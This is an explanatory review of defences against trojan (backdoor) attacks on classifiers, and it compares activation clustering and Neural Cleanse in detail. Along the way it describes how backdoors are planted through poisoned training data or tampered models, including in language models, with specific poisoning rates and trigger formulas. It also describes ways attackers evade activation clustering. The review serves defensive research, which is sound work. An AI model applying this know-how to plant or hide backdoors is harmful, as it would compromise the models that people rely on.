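# Four trojan defences compared: when they run, what access they need, and whether large triggers defeat them

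## Trojan attacks and the three questions a defender must answer

A trojan attack, or backdoor attack, corrupts a machine-learning model so that it works normally until its input contains a secret pattern, the trigger, and then gives an answer the attacker chose. Researchers have studied such attacks mostly on image classifiers. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small images of animals and vehicles).

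An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a probability for each class, such as 0.95 for "stop sign", 0.04 for "speed limit" and 0.01 for "warning sign". The class with the highest probability becomes the label. The classifier is a neural network, made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer. Training adjusts the network's settings, called weights, until its labels match those people gave to a large set of example images. This procedure does not distinguish patterns the owner wanted the network to learn from patterns someone else inserted.

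In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard demonstration of a trojan attack. They trained a detector of American road signs on ordinary photographs plus copies of stop-sign photographs with a small sticker added to the sign and the label changed to "speed limit". With a yellow square as the sticker, the trojaned network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, against 90.0% for a network trained only on the ordinary photographs. It classified about 90% of the stop signs with stickers as speed limits. This percentage is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's target label. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck to it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

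Trojans differ from the better-known adversarial examples. According to Wang, Yao and colleagues in *Neural Cleanse*, an adversarial example is a change crafted for one particular image, useless on others, and it works on a model that nobody has tampered with. A trojan requires tampering with the model first, but the same trigger then works repeatedly. A trigger that works on inputs of every class is called input-agnostic. One that works only on classes the attacker selected is called source-specific, and is harder to find.

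### How a trojan gets in

An attacker can plant a trojan by changing only the training data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) assumes an adversary who alters some of the training samples and their labels but takes no part in the training. The adversary could be a malicious crowdworker or data curator, or anyone who compromises a data source.

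An attacker may need to poison very little of the training data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added 57 doctored photographs to a face-recognition training set of around 600,000. The trained model identified more than 90% of faces as the person the attacker had picked when a certain pair of purple sunglasses was pasted on. The attacker did not know the model's design or the rest of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that an attacker needs nearly the same number of malicious documents however large the training set is.

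An attacker can also insert a trojan through the model itself. Training is expensive, so many users outsource it to a cloud service or adapt a pre-trained model they download. Gu and colleagues showed that both practices are risky, because whoever trains the model can change its weights in any way. Users can test the model they receive on held-out images, but a trojaned model passes because none of those images contains the trigger. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, the trojaned networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the network trained without a trojan.

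Retraining a model for a new task does not reliably remove the trojan. After the trojaned network for American road signs was retrained on Swedish ones, it scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. In 2017, few people seem to have been checking the models they downloaded. At the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pre-trained models, Gu and colleagues found 22 model pages without a checksum, the digital fingerprint that lets a user confirm that a file is the original. One well-liked model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch.

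Uploading a trojaned model to a sharing platform is still a basic scenario in current work. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) also describes an attack that involves no training, in which the attacker flips bits in a computer's memory to change the weights of a model already in use.

### Trigger size and trigger transparency

Wang and colleagues describe the stamping of a trigger onto an image with one formula, applied to each pixel:

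new pixel = (1 − m) × old pixel + m × pattern

The pattern is the trigger's colour value at that pixel. The number m sets how far the pattern replaces the picture. It lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from pixel to pixel. If a pixel has brightness 200, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the pattern value is 50, then m = 1 makes the new pixel 50. With m = 0.3 it is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 50 = 155, which is darker than the original, and with m = 0 it stays at 200.

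A trigger's size is the share of pixels where m is above zero. Its transparency is how much of the original image shows through in those pixels, or 1 − m, so an opaque sticker has a transparency of 0%. Three triggers from the literature compare as follows on a 32 × 32 image, which has 1,024 pixels.

| Trigger | Pixels changed | Size | m in those pixels | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 white square | 16 | 1.6% | 1 | 0% |
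| 16 × 16 white square | 256 | 25% | 1 | 0% |
| Cartoon blended over the whole image | 1,024 | 100% | 0.3 | 70% |

The cartoon is a picture of Hello Kitty. Chen, Liu and colleagues introduced it as a trigger, blending it over photographs of faces with the same m everywhere, and it has become the usual example of a whole-image trigger. The table's version, at 70% transparency, comes from *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which used it to test its own defence. It is both the largest and the faintest of the three triggers. A defence that copes with faint triggers may therefore still fail on large ones, or the reverse, so the two properties need separate tests.

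### Four defences and when they run

Anyone choosing a trojan defence has to consider when it runs, what access it needs, and whether it still works as the trigger grows. Four methods published in 2018 and 2019 differ on these points. Activation clustering, from Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, sorts the training samples of each class into two groups by the activations they produce and looks for a group that got its label for the wrong reason. Neural Cleanse, from Wang and colleagues, searches for the smallest pattern that pushes all images into a given class and flags a class that needs a far smaller pattern than the rest. SentiNet, from Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), cuts out the part of an incoming image that most influenced the prediction and pastes it onto clean images to see whether their labels change too. STRIP, from Gao and colleagues, blends an incoming image with a series of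 clean ones and flags it if the predictions hardly vary. These methods are old by the field's standards but still in use. Abad and colleagues found that STRIP was among the three defences that later papers most often chose as a baseline.

Activation clustering and Neural Cleanse are offline checks, which the defender runs before deploying the model. Activation clustering inspects the training data, though it first has to train a network on that data to get the activations. Neural Cleanse inspects the finished model. SentiNet and STRIP are run-time checks, which inspect each input as the deployed model receives it.

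An offline check can take hours, and it can stop a bad model from ever going into service. But if the defender has only the model, the trigger is unknown and could have any shape, colour or position. A run-time check can examine the triggered image, but only at the moment of attack, and it must finish before the system acts, for example before a car drives on or a door opens. A defender can use both kinds of check. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on trojans, concludes that robust security takes defences at every stage of the supply chain, and that the problem remains difficult.

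### What the defender must hold

A defender's access to the training data depends on how it obtained the model. An organisation that collects its own data from crowdworkers can inspect the whole training set, including any poisoned samples. A customer who downloads a finished model does not have that data, and Gao and colleagues point out that an attacker is very unlikely to supply the poisoned samples. A customer who provides the data for outsourced training is little better off, because the trainer can poison its own copy while the customer's stays clean. Neither customer can use activation clustering, which needs the poisoned samples.

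Defences need different levels of access to the model. *STEP* (2026), a defence for audio models, assumes the defender can submit an input and see only the predicted label. Output-only access also gives the probability of each class, which is all STRIP needs. Internal access lets the defender read activations or compute gradients. Gradients measure how much an output would shift if a pixel or a value inside the network changed slightly. Activation clustering uses activations, while Neural Cleanse and SentiNet compute gradients.

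Papers tend to describe the access a defence needs as "white-box" or "black-box", but they don't all define these terms the same way. Gao and colleagues use "white-box" to mean access to the model's inner neurons, while Abad and colleagues use it to mean access to the architecture, weights, training procedure and training data together. Comparing methods by these labels can easily mislead, so it is safer to check exactly what each method reads.

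Neural Cleanse, SentiNet and STRIP also require held-out clean samples, a small set of inputs the defender knows are free of triggers. Abad and colleagues call this a standard assumption, and it is probably a mild one for most users. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, however, argue that trusted sets are hard to obtain because vetting data is costly, and they present activation clustering as the first method of its kind that doesn't need one.

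### Why an attacker might choose a large trigger

A large trigger can be inconspicuous. Sunglasses cover a good part of a face without attracting attention, and stickers spread across a road sign pass for graffiti, an example that Gao and colleagues give. Both kinds of trigger already existed when Wang and colleagues wrote that a large trigger would be noticed, though they allowed that there might be ways to enlarge one and keep it unobtrusive.

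Faint overlays are subtler still. Chen, Liu and colleagues blended Hello Kitty into 115 training images at strength m = 0.02, which changes each pixel value by at most about 5 out of 255. Attacks using the same picture at m = 0.2 then succeeded 83% of the time, or 99.89% with 577 poisoned images. At m = 0.2 the cartoon is visible, like a watermark, but a pattern of random noise is still hard to see. An attacker can therefore keep the trigger almost invisible in the training data, which a person might look through, and strengthen it later.

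Once a model is deployed, there may well be nobody looking at its inputs. A camera at a gate or on a car sends its pictures straight to the model, and a human sees them only if the system raises an alert. Chou et al. and Gao et al. both use this point to argue that visible triggers should be taken seriously.

Large triggers may also be easier to train into a model. In one set of experiments by Chen, Liu and colleagues, black-framed glasses needed about ten times as many poisoned images as purple sunglasses to reach the same success rate. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is because the sunglasses cover more of the area around the eyes. They also concede that an attacker standing in front of someone else's camera may not be able to alter the entire image. Whole-image overlays are therefore mainly a threat to systems that accept image files, while glasses and stickers work in front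 of a camera.

According to Abad and colleagues, most published evaluations use simple, visible patches, so they don't show whether large triggers defeat a defence. Gao and colleagues say large triggers can evade Neural Cleanse and SentiNet but not activation clustering or STRIP. They invented STRIP, so their account needs checking against the papers on the other three defences.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

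A run-time check can make two kinds of error. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags as trojaned. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of trojaned inputs that it lets through. Suppose a system receives 1,000 clean images and 200 trojaned ones. If the check flags 10 of the clean images, the FRR is 10/1,000, or 1%. If it lets through 3 of the trojaned images, the FAR is 3/200, or 1.5%.

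The defender can usually lower one rate by moving a threshold, but this raises the other. A stricter setting might flag 30 clean images and miss a single trojaned one, for an FRR of 3% and a FAR of 0.5%. Gao and colleagues regard the FAR as the security concern and say that designers usually accept a slightly higher FRR to reduce it. Because clean inputs vastly outnumber attacks, even a small increase in the FRR can add many false alarms. A camera system that handles 100,000 clean images a day at an FRR of 1% produces 1,000 false alarms daily, and a handful of genuine alarms could easily go unnoticed among them.

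Both rates suit SentiNet and STRIP, which classify one input at a time. Neural Cleanse classifies a whole model, and the main evidence for it is its classification of six trojaned models and their clean counterparts. Activation clustering classifies training samples, so its errors are leaving poisoned samples in the data and removing clean ones.

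## Activation clustering: inspecting the training data

A stop sign with a sticker on it, mislabelled "speed limit", ends up in the same class as genuine speed-limit signs, but the network responds to the features of a stop sign plus the sticker rather than to those of a speed-limit sign. Chen and colleagues reasoned that this difference should show up in the network's activations even though the labels are identical, and they built activation clustering to find it.

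### From a training set to pairs of clusters

The defender first trains a network on the untrusted data, including the poisoned samples, so the network learns the trojan. The defender then runs every training sample through it again and records the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output, as a list of numbers. Chen and colleagues use only this layer because earlier ones respond to low-level features that reveal little about poison. On handwritten digits, detection improved when they left out the earlier layers.

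Next the defender sorts the lists by label and treats each class separately. Distances between lists this long don't separate near points from far ones well, so the defender reduces each list to ten numbers using independent component analysis, which re-expresses data as a few statistically independent signals. Six or fourteen numbers worked about as well.

The last step is k-means clustering with two clusters. The algorithm places two centres among the samples, assigns each sample to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats until the assignments settle. In the original experiments, poisoned samples landed in a different cluster from the legitimate ones more than 99% of the time. But k-means always returns two clusters, even for a class with no poisoned samples, so the defender has to decide whether either is suspicious.

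### Three rules for recognising poison

Chen and colleagues call their most reliable rule exclusionary reclassification. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the samples left out. Clean samples should mostly receive their own label. Poisoned ones should mostly receive the label of the class they came from, because the new network has never learned the trigger. The score is

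score = samples classified as their own label ÷ samples classified as the most common other class

A score below one indicates poison, and the class in the denominator is then the probable source.

In one test, the researchers poisoned the digit zero class with doctored nines. Of every 100 samples in the suspect cluster, the new network classified 1 as a zero and 90 as nines, for a score of 1/90, or about 0.01. When the class contained no poison, the score was 15.18, meaning that samples received their own label about fifteen times as often as any other. (The published percentages don't quite fit this figure. They show 96% of the clean samples receiving their own label, which implies a score of at least 20 even allowing for rounding, but either score is far above one.) Across ten classes from three datasets, the poisoned versions scored between 0 and 0.13 and the clean versions between 3.54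 and 315.5.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the defender can compare the sizes of the two clusters instead. If 15% of a class is poisoned, k-means should split it roughly 15 to 85, whereas clean classes tend to split more evenly. The defender sets a ceiling on the share of a class that an attacker could have poisoned, and flags any cluster whose share is below it. However, clean images of the digit four split 30 to 70, while a class of road signs with 30% poison split 29 to 71. A ceiling high enough to flag the poisoned signs is therefore within about one percentage point of flagging the clean fours.

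The remaining rule uses the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well clusters fit the data. For each sample, *a* is its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and *b* is its average distance to the members of the other cluster. The sample's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, and the class's score is the average over its samples. A score near 1 means the two clusters are tight and far apart, and one near 0 means they overlap. Clean classes scored 0.07 to 0.11 and most poisoned ones 0.13 to 0.33, so Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. In their table, poisoned classes scored higher than the same classes without poison except for warning signs, which scored 0.09 either way, although they write that the increase was consistent.

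A person can check a suspect cluster by looking at its images. In the road-sign data, a mosaic of the cluster showed stop signs with sticky notes, all labelled as speed limits. The defender can then delete the poison and retrain, or relabel it with its true class and train a little longer. On a digit classifier whose training data was 33% poison, the second option took 14 passes through the relabelled samples, compared with 80 passes through the full data to train from scratch. It cut the error on a mix of clean and triggered test images from over 31% for every digit to 1.6% or less.

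### Results on digits, road signs and film reviews

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two image datasets and one of text.

| Dataset | Trigger | Share poisoned | Accuracy in separating poison from clean samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST handwritten digits | Inverted pixels in the bottom-right corner | 10%, 15%, 33% | 99.97% at 10%, nearly identical at the higher rates |
| LISA traffic signs | Image of a sticky note on a stop sign | 15%, 33% | 100% |
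| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | The signature "-travelerthehorse" after a positive review | 10% | 100% |

These scores are near-perfect, but the poisoning rates were high. The traffic-sign results cover only heavy poisoning, because the researchers could not plant a working trojan with 10% poison or less.

To test whether the activations were needed, they also clustered the raw pixels of the digits. At 10% poison, this gave an average accuracy of 58.6%, about 41 percentage points lower than clustering activations. For the digits five to nine, the gap was between 46 and 53 points. The average gap shrinks to about 9 points when a third of each class is poison, because clustering raw pixels then reaches 90.8%. Accuracy is a slightly odd measure here, since a defender who flagged nothing at 10% poison would score 90%. The F1 score is more informative because it combines the share of flagged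 samples that are poison with the share of poison that gets flagged. It was 15.8% for raw pixels and 99.96% for activations.

If a class naturally contains several kinds of image, clustering might separate those kinds rather than the poisoned images from the clean ones. To test this, the researchers merged sevens, eights and nines into one class and poisoned it with doctored fours, fives and sixes. They also poisoned the warning signs, a class that ranges from pedestrian crossings to merging lanes, with both stop signs and speed limits. Accuracy stayed at 99.9% or higher in all these tests.

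### Who can run it

The defender needs the poisoned training set and the activations of a network trained on it, but not the trigger, the target label, the poisoning rate or any trusted data. Without trusted data, however, the defender must guess how much an attacker could have poisoned to apply the size rule, and Chen and colleagues say that a clean dataset would give a better threshold for the silhouette score.

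Someone who only downloads a model lacks the poisoned samples. If they ran their own clean images through it, k-means would still divide each class in two, but both clusters would be clean. An attacker who trains the model can also directly penalise differences between poisoned and clean activations. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) lists several published attacks that do this.

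### Does a large trigger matter?

Activation clustering does not measure the trigger. The defender compares only the last hidden layer's activations, which form a list of the same length whether the trigger is a sticker on 2% of an image or a pattern across all of it. This is presumably why Gao and colleagues count activation clustering among the defences that large triggers do not evade. The inference is reasonable, but Chen and colleagues did not test it. They used a corner pattern, a sticky note and a made-up signature as triggers, each at a single size.

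In the closest thing to a direct test, Huang, Liu and Wang (2023) attacked networks that identify how a radio signal encodes its data (*Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers*). Their trigger was a run of random values added to a signal 128 points long. Activation clustering detected the poison more often as the trigger grew, because the activations of poisoned and clean samples differed more. That supports the inference and suggests that a larger trigger helps the defender. But poisoned samples made up 40% of the target class, and results for radio signals may not hold for photographs.

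Qi and colleagues provide indirect evidence for images. They tested activation clustering against small patches and faint whole-image overlays, removing any cluster smaller than 35% of its class. The overlay was the Hello Kitty picture at 80% transparency on the first two datasets below, and random noise on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

| Training data | Poison in the training set | Patch: poison removed | Whole-image overlay: poison removed |
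|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 150 samples | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 samples | 100% | 85.3% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 0.5% for the patch, 0.3% for the overlay | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| Imagenette | 1% for the patch, 0.3% for the overlay | 0% | 0% |

The defence clearly failed against the large trigger in the top row, even though the researchers trained with and without random changes to the images and reported whichever result was better for the defence. But the overlay was faint as well as large, so either property could have caused the failure. The other rows also make it hard to attribute the failure to size alone. With twice as many poisoned samples, the method caught most of the overlay's poison, though it also discarded 16.1% of the clean data. On Imagenette, it missed the patch too.

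The poisoned activations were still separable from the clean ones. SPECTRE, a later defence that also analyses activations but uses statistics less easily skewed by outliers, removed 96.4% of the overlay's poison in the 150-sample test. Two-way clustering with a size rule missed this separation. So a whole-image trigger can get past activation clustering, but probably by weakening the signal when few samples are poisoned. An experiment that varied trigger size on images while holding transparency and the poisoning rate fixed would settle whether size itself matters, but nobody seems to have run one.

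### Too little poison, or too much

The way k-means splits a class may explain why 150 poisoned samples escaped detection and 300 mostly did not. K-means is designed to minimise the total squared distance between samples and their cluster's centre. Let *f* be the poisoned share of a class and *D* the distance between the centres of its poisoned and clean samples. Separating the poisoned samples from the clean ones lowers the average squared distance by f(1 − f)D². Splitting the class in half along a natural difference, such as light and dark backgrounds, lowers it by d²/4, where *d* is the distance between the centres of the two halves.

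Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so 150 poisoned samples make *f* about 0.03. *D* must then be about three times *d* for splitting off the poison to be the better choice. With 300 samples the required ratio falls to 2.2, and at 10% poison it is 1.7. The calculation is idealised, but it shows how quickly poison loses influence over the split as its share shrinks. When the split follows the natural division instead, both clusters are large and the poison sits inside one of them, so the size rule flags neither. The results of Qi and colleagues fit this account, because in the 150-sample overlay test the method removed no clean samples either. Retraining would probably not help, since a cluster that is about 94% clean will mostly receive its own label.

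Low poisoning rates are realistic, as the sunglasses attack and the findings of Souly and colleagues showed. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a theoretical reason, based on comparing a linear model with a single neuron that can adapt to the trigger. To succeed with a hundredth of the poison, an attacker must make the trigger ten times stronger against the linear model, but only about 3.2 times stronger against the adaptive neuron, where the required strength grows with the fourth root of the reduction. In the paper's experiments on real image datasets, networks free to learn their own features also needed weaker triggers.

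Heavy poisoning can defeat the size rule as well. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) applied the same 35% cut-off to CIFAR-10 images with a small white square as the trigger. The method caught 91.6% of the poisoned images when they made up 1% of the training set and 96.0% at 5%, but none at 10%, although the trojan worked on 97.2% of triggered images.

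The likely reason is that all the poison goes into one class. If poison makes up a share *p* of the whole dataset and the target class originally had a share *q*, the poisoned share of that class becomes p/(q + p). Each CIFAR-10 class starts with a tenth of the images. At 5% poison, the poisoned share of the target class is 0.05/0.15, or 33%, just under the cut-off. At 10%, it is 0.10/0.20, or 50%, so there is no minority cluster to flag. On a set of chest X-rays with a larger target class, 10% poison made up 28% of the class, and the method caught 99.5% of the poisoned images.

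Tamang did not inspect the clusters and presents this explanation as consistent with the data but unconfirmed. Another detector, which looks for samples far from their class average, also dropped to near chance at 10%, and Tamang does not explain why. The cause may be the same. When half of a class is poison, the average lies midway between the clean and poisoned samples, so neither group stands out.

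Raising the cut-off would cause more false alarms, and some occur already. Tamang ran training five times on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, changing only the random starting point. The method flagged 3.0% of the images in one run, 3.5% in another, and none in the other three.

### Do poisoned and clean activations have to separate?

The method depends on the activations forming two groups. Chen and colleagues hypothesised that they do so because a poisoned sample still looks mostly like its source class, and a network that works well on clean data must keep the source and target classes apart. The network does not have a comparable need to learn the differences within a class. In their merged class of sevens, eights and nines, the poisoned samples lay close to genuine fours, fives and sixes, while the three legitimate digits were much less distinct from one another.

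The researchers also saw no obvious way for an attacker who controls only the data to get around the method, though they called for more work on the question. Four years later, Qi and colleagues found one. They confirmed that poisoned and clean samples separate visibly under six standard attacks, then designed poison that reduces the separation. With their modified overlay, the silhouette score between poisoned and clean samples fell from 0.26 to 0.11. Activation clustering removed none of the poison, and SPECTRE removed only 6.9%. The change also lowered the attack success rate from 89.0% to 76.5%. The two groups were still not identical, and the disguise weakened considerably as the number of poisoned samples approached 1,000. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) adds that triggers may leave no strong cluster if they differ from sample to sample or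 if their influence spreads over many neurons.

The choice of layer also matters. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) plotted activations from shallow, middle and deep layers of a network trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. When the attacker relabelled each class as the next one, images poisoned with a simple patch were separate from clean images in the shallow and middle layers but mixed with them in the deep layers. Chen's digit experiments used the same relabelling scheme, and clustering on the last hidden layer worked almost perfectly, so a result on small digits may not hold for deeper networks and more varied images. The comparison is loose because Hou and colleagues judged separation by eye on plots that mixed all the classes, whereas activation clustering examines one class at a time. Their method gathers unusual activations from every hidden layer and treats the more stable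 of two clusters as poison, so it doesn't rely on cluster size.

Activation clustering can fail for a different reason when a network is trained for several tasks at once. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) poisoned a speech model that transcribes recordings and also reports the speaker's gender, age and emotion. The trigger was the click of a typewriter key. They attacked each of the four tasks in turn, and clustering the activations into two groups failed on all of them. The samples split into men and women, except when gender was itself the target. This is roughly what Chen's hypothesis would predict, since training on several tasks rewards the model for learning differences within a class. Four clusters did isolate the poison, but Fortier and colleagues found that number by trial and error, using knowledge of which samples were poisoned, which a defender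 would not have.

Without a trigger, poisoned examples may not take a separate route through the network that activation clustering can detect. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) replaced secure code in the training data with working but vulnerable versions and left the accompanying descriptions unmarked. Even with 20% poison, the best F1 score for activation clustering was 0.40. This attack is not a trojan in the usual sense, so the low score mostly reflects a task the method wasn't built for. The false alarms on clean data are more troubling because they don't depend on the kind of attack. Accuracy there ranged from 0.99 down to 0.39, depending on the model and clustering technique, and at the low end a defender would discard 61% of a clean dataset.

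## Neural Cleanse: reconstructing the trigger before deployment

Wang and colleagues designed Neural Cleanse for people who download a finished model and so cannot use activation clustering. It looks for a label that the model can be made to assign to every image by adding an unusually small pattern.

### A shortcut to the target label

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label. In a clean model, moving every image into the "speed limit" region takes a large change, because stop signs and yield signs must lose their own features and acquire those of a speed-limit sign. A trojan creates a shortcut, because adding the trigger is enough to move any image into the target region.

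Wang and colleagues express this as a pair of inequalities. Let δ(i) be the smallest change that moves all images into label *i*, let *t* be the attacker's target label, and let |T| be the size of the trigger. Then

δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other label *i*

The left-hand inequality follows from the definition of a trojan. The attacker's trigger already moves all images into the target label, so the smallest pattern that does this can't be larger than the trigger. The right-hand inequality is an assumption that the attacker chose a trigger much smaller than the change any clean label requires. A large enough trigger violates it.

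*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) points out that the argument also depends on the trigger working on images of every class. Finding source-specific triggers therefore requires a different search.

### Searching for the smallest pattern

The search uses the stamping formula given earlier, with a mask value m and a colour value for each pixel. The defender picks a label, stamps a trial pattern on a batch of clean images, and adjusts the mask and the colours step by step to minimise

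classification loss + λ × L1 norm of the mask

The classification loss measures how far the network is from giving the chosen label. For one image it is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability of that label, so it is 4.6 when *p* is 0.01 and 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. The L1 norm is the sum of m over all pixels. For an opaque trigger it equals the number of pixels covered, so it is 16 for a 4 × 4 square. On a 32 × 32 image, the Hello Kitty overlay at 70% transparency has a norm of 0.3 × 1,024, or about 307, which is more than the 256 of an opaque 16 × 16 square. The norm therefore depends on both size and transparency, and a faint trigger that covers the whole image can count as a large one.

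The weight λ sets how heavily the search penalises a larger mask. Suppose two patterns both bring *p* to 0.99, one with a norm of 16 and the other 64. With λ at 0.01, their totals are 0.17 and 0.65, so the search favours the smaller pattern. If λ is too high, the mask shrinks until the pattern stops working, and if it is too low, the mask stays larger than necessary.

Wang (2018) solves this in *visualizer.py*, the program that runs the search, by changing λ during the search. λ starts at zero, so the program first looks for any pattern that works, however large. Once at least 99% of the images have received the chosen label for ten rounds in a row, the program switches the penalty on. It then multiplies λ by 1.5 after each further run of ten successful rounds, and divides it by about 1.8 after each run of ten rounds below 99%. The program keeps the smallest mask that reached 99%.

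The defender needs a graphics processor, the model's gradients and a batch of clean images for every step of the search. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues used the model's training images, which a customer may not have. They could still tell every trojaned model from its clean counterpart when they repeated the experiments with half of each test set, which for the smallest dataset was 325 photographs of 65 people.

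### Finding the label that stands out

The defender runs one search per label, gets a norm from each, and has to decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. Neural Cleanse measures each norm's distance from the median norm. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the norms follow a normal distribution. A label's anomaly index is its norm's distance from the median divided by this scaled MAD. An index above 2 marks an outlier, and the defender considers only outliers with norms below the median.

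The researchers' own example is a trojaned network that recognises the 43 German traffic signs of the GTSRB dataset. The median norm was 64.47 and the scaled deviation 13.24, while one label had a norm of just 16.12. Its index is

(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65

This is well above 2, so the method reports a trojan and names the label as its target. In this model, the method flags a label only if its norm is below 64.47 − 2 × 13.24, or about 38.

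The calculation needs a fair number of labels to work. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proved that a model with two labels always has an index of 0.67. The median of two norms lies halfway between them, so each norm's distance from it equals the MAD. The two cancel, leaving 1/1.4826. Neural Cleanse will therefore pass any two-class model, such as one that sorts scans into healthy and diseased, whether or not it contains a trojan.

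### Six trojaned models

Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned models. They trained four on data in which the poisoned images had a white square in the bottom-right corner. The other two, both face recognisers, came from researchers who had designed the triggers to excite particular neurons strongly. In the table below, the original norm is that of the attacker's trigger, and the reconstructed norm is that of the pattern Neural Cleanse found.

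| Model | Task | Labels | Trigger's share of the image | Original norm | Reconstructed norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 2.0% | 16 | 12.0 |
| GTSRB | Traffic signs | 43 | 1.6% | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube Face | Faces | 1,283 | 1.0% | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig | Faces | 65 | 1.1% | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Square | Faces | 2,622 | 7% | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Watermark | Faces | 2,622 | 7% | 3,598 | 574.2 |

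The anomaly index was above 3 for all six trojaned models and below 2 for all their clean counterparts. The target label had the smallest norm in every trojaned model. Neural Cleanse still detected the trojan in all four models where the researchers replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels.

On four of the six models, the method flagged only the target label. On the other two, it also flagged untargeted labels, 23 on YouTube Face and one on Trojan Square. Wang and colleagues regard these false positives as harmless, because the flagged labels are easier to reach than the others and repairing them lowers accuracy by less than 1%. That is fair when the model contains a trojan, but a false positive on a clean model is more serious because it may lead the user to reject a good product. There is less evidence on this than there appears to be, because the two models with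 2,622 labels share one clean counterpart.

The threshold is also rough. Wang and colleagues say that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, assuming a normal distribution. But about 2.3% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations below the mean, so a model with 1,282 innocent labels should produce about 29 false flags by chance. The 23 false flags on YouTube Face would fit that. But none of the clean YouTube Face model's 1,283 labels crossed the threshold, so its norms can't have followed a normal distribution. Whether or not the norms are normally distributed, an index slightly above 2 is weak evidence.

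### Small patterns in clean models, and deeper networks

Some clean models contain shortcuts that nobody planted. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a search on CIFAR-10 that found a near-perfect trigger for the untampered class "airplane". The pattern looked like an actual airplane. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* calls such patterns natural triggers and says they cause substantial numbers of false positives. One of the programme's teams built a filter, Ex-Ray, that compares a reconstructed trigger with the ordinary differences between the source and target classes and discards the trigger if the two largely match. Adding the filter improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

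Network depth may be a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues tested networks with at most 16 layers. Qiu and colleagues ran the released code on networks with 19 to 152 layers, using small white triggers that covered about 3.5% of the image, well within the method's intended range. They trained four network designs on each of two datasets, with a clean and a trojaned version of each combination. Neural Cleanse classified both versions correctly for only one of the eight combinations, the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10. For two networks on GTSRB, it flagged both versions as trojaned. For the other five combinations, it flagged neither.

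As the networks got deeper, the reconstructed patterns looked less like the trigger and more like the target class. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the search gets harder because deeper networks extract more abstract features. Badly chosen settings can also make the search fail, so some of these failures may be avoidable. Still, the triggers were small and simple, and a defender who downloads a modern network has no known trigger to use when tuning the settings.

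### What the search costs

The defender must run a separate search for every label, so the running time grows with the number of labels. On YouTube Face, one label took 14.6 seconds on average on a single graphics processor, and all 1,283 took 5.2 hours. For the larger face recognisers with 2,622 labels, Wang and colleagues estimated that a full scan would take up to 17 days.

Neural Cleanse reduces the scan time by stopping most of the searches early. After about ten rounds, the ranking of labels by trigger norm barely changes, and the remaining rounds mostly fine-tune the patterns. The defender can therefore run a short search on every label, then a full one on only the 100 labels with the smallest norms. Another 100 labels chosen at random also get a full search, to estimate the median and spread of the norms. On YouTube Face, the short searches took 35 minutes and the full ones 44, or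 1.3 hours in total. The anomaly index was 3.92, compared with 3.91 for the full scan, and the number of false positives fell from 23 to 9.

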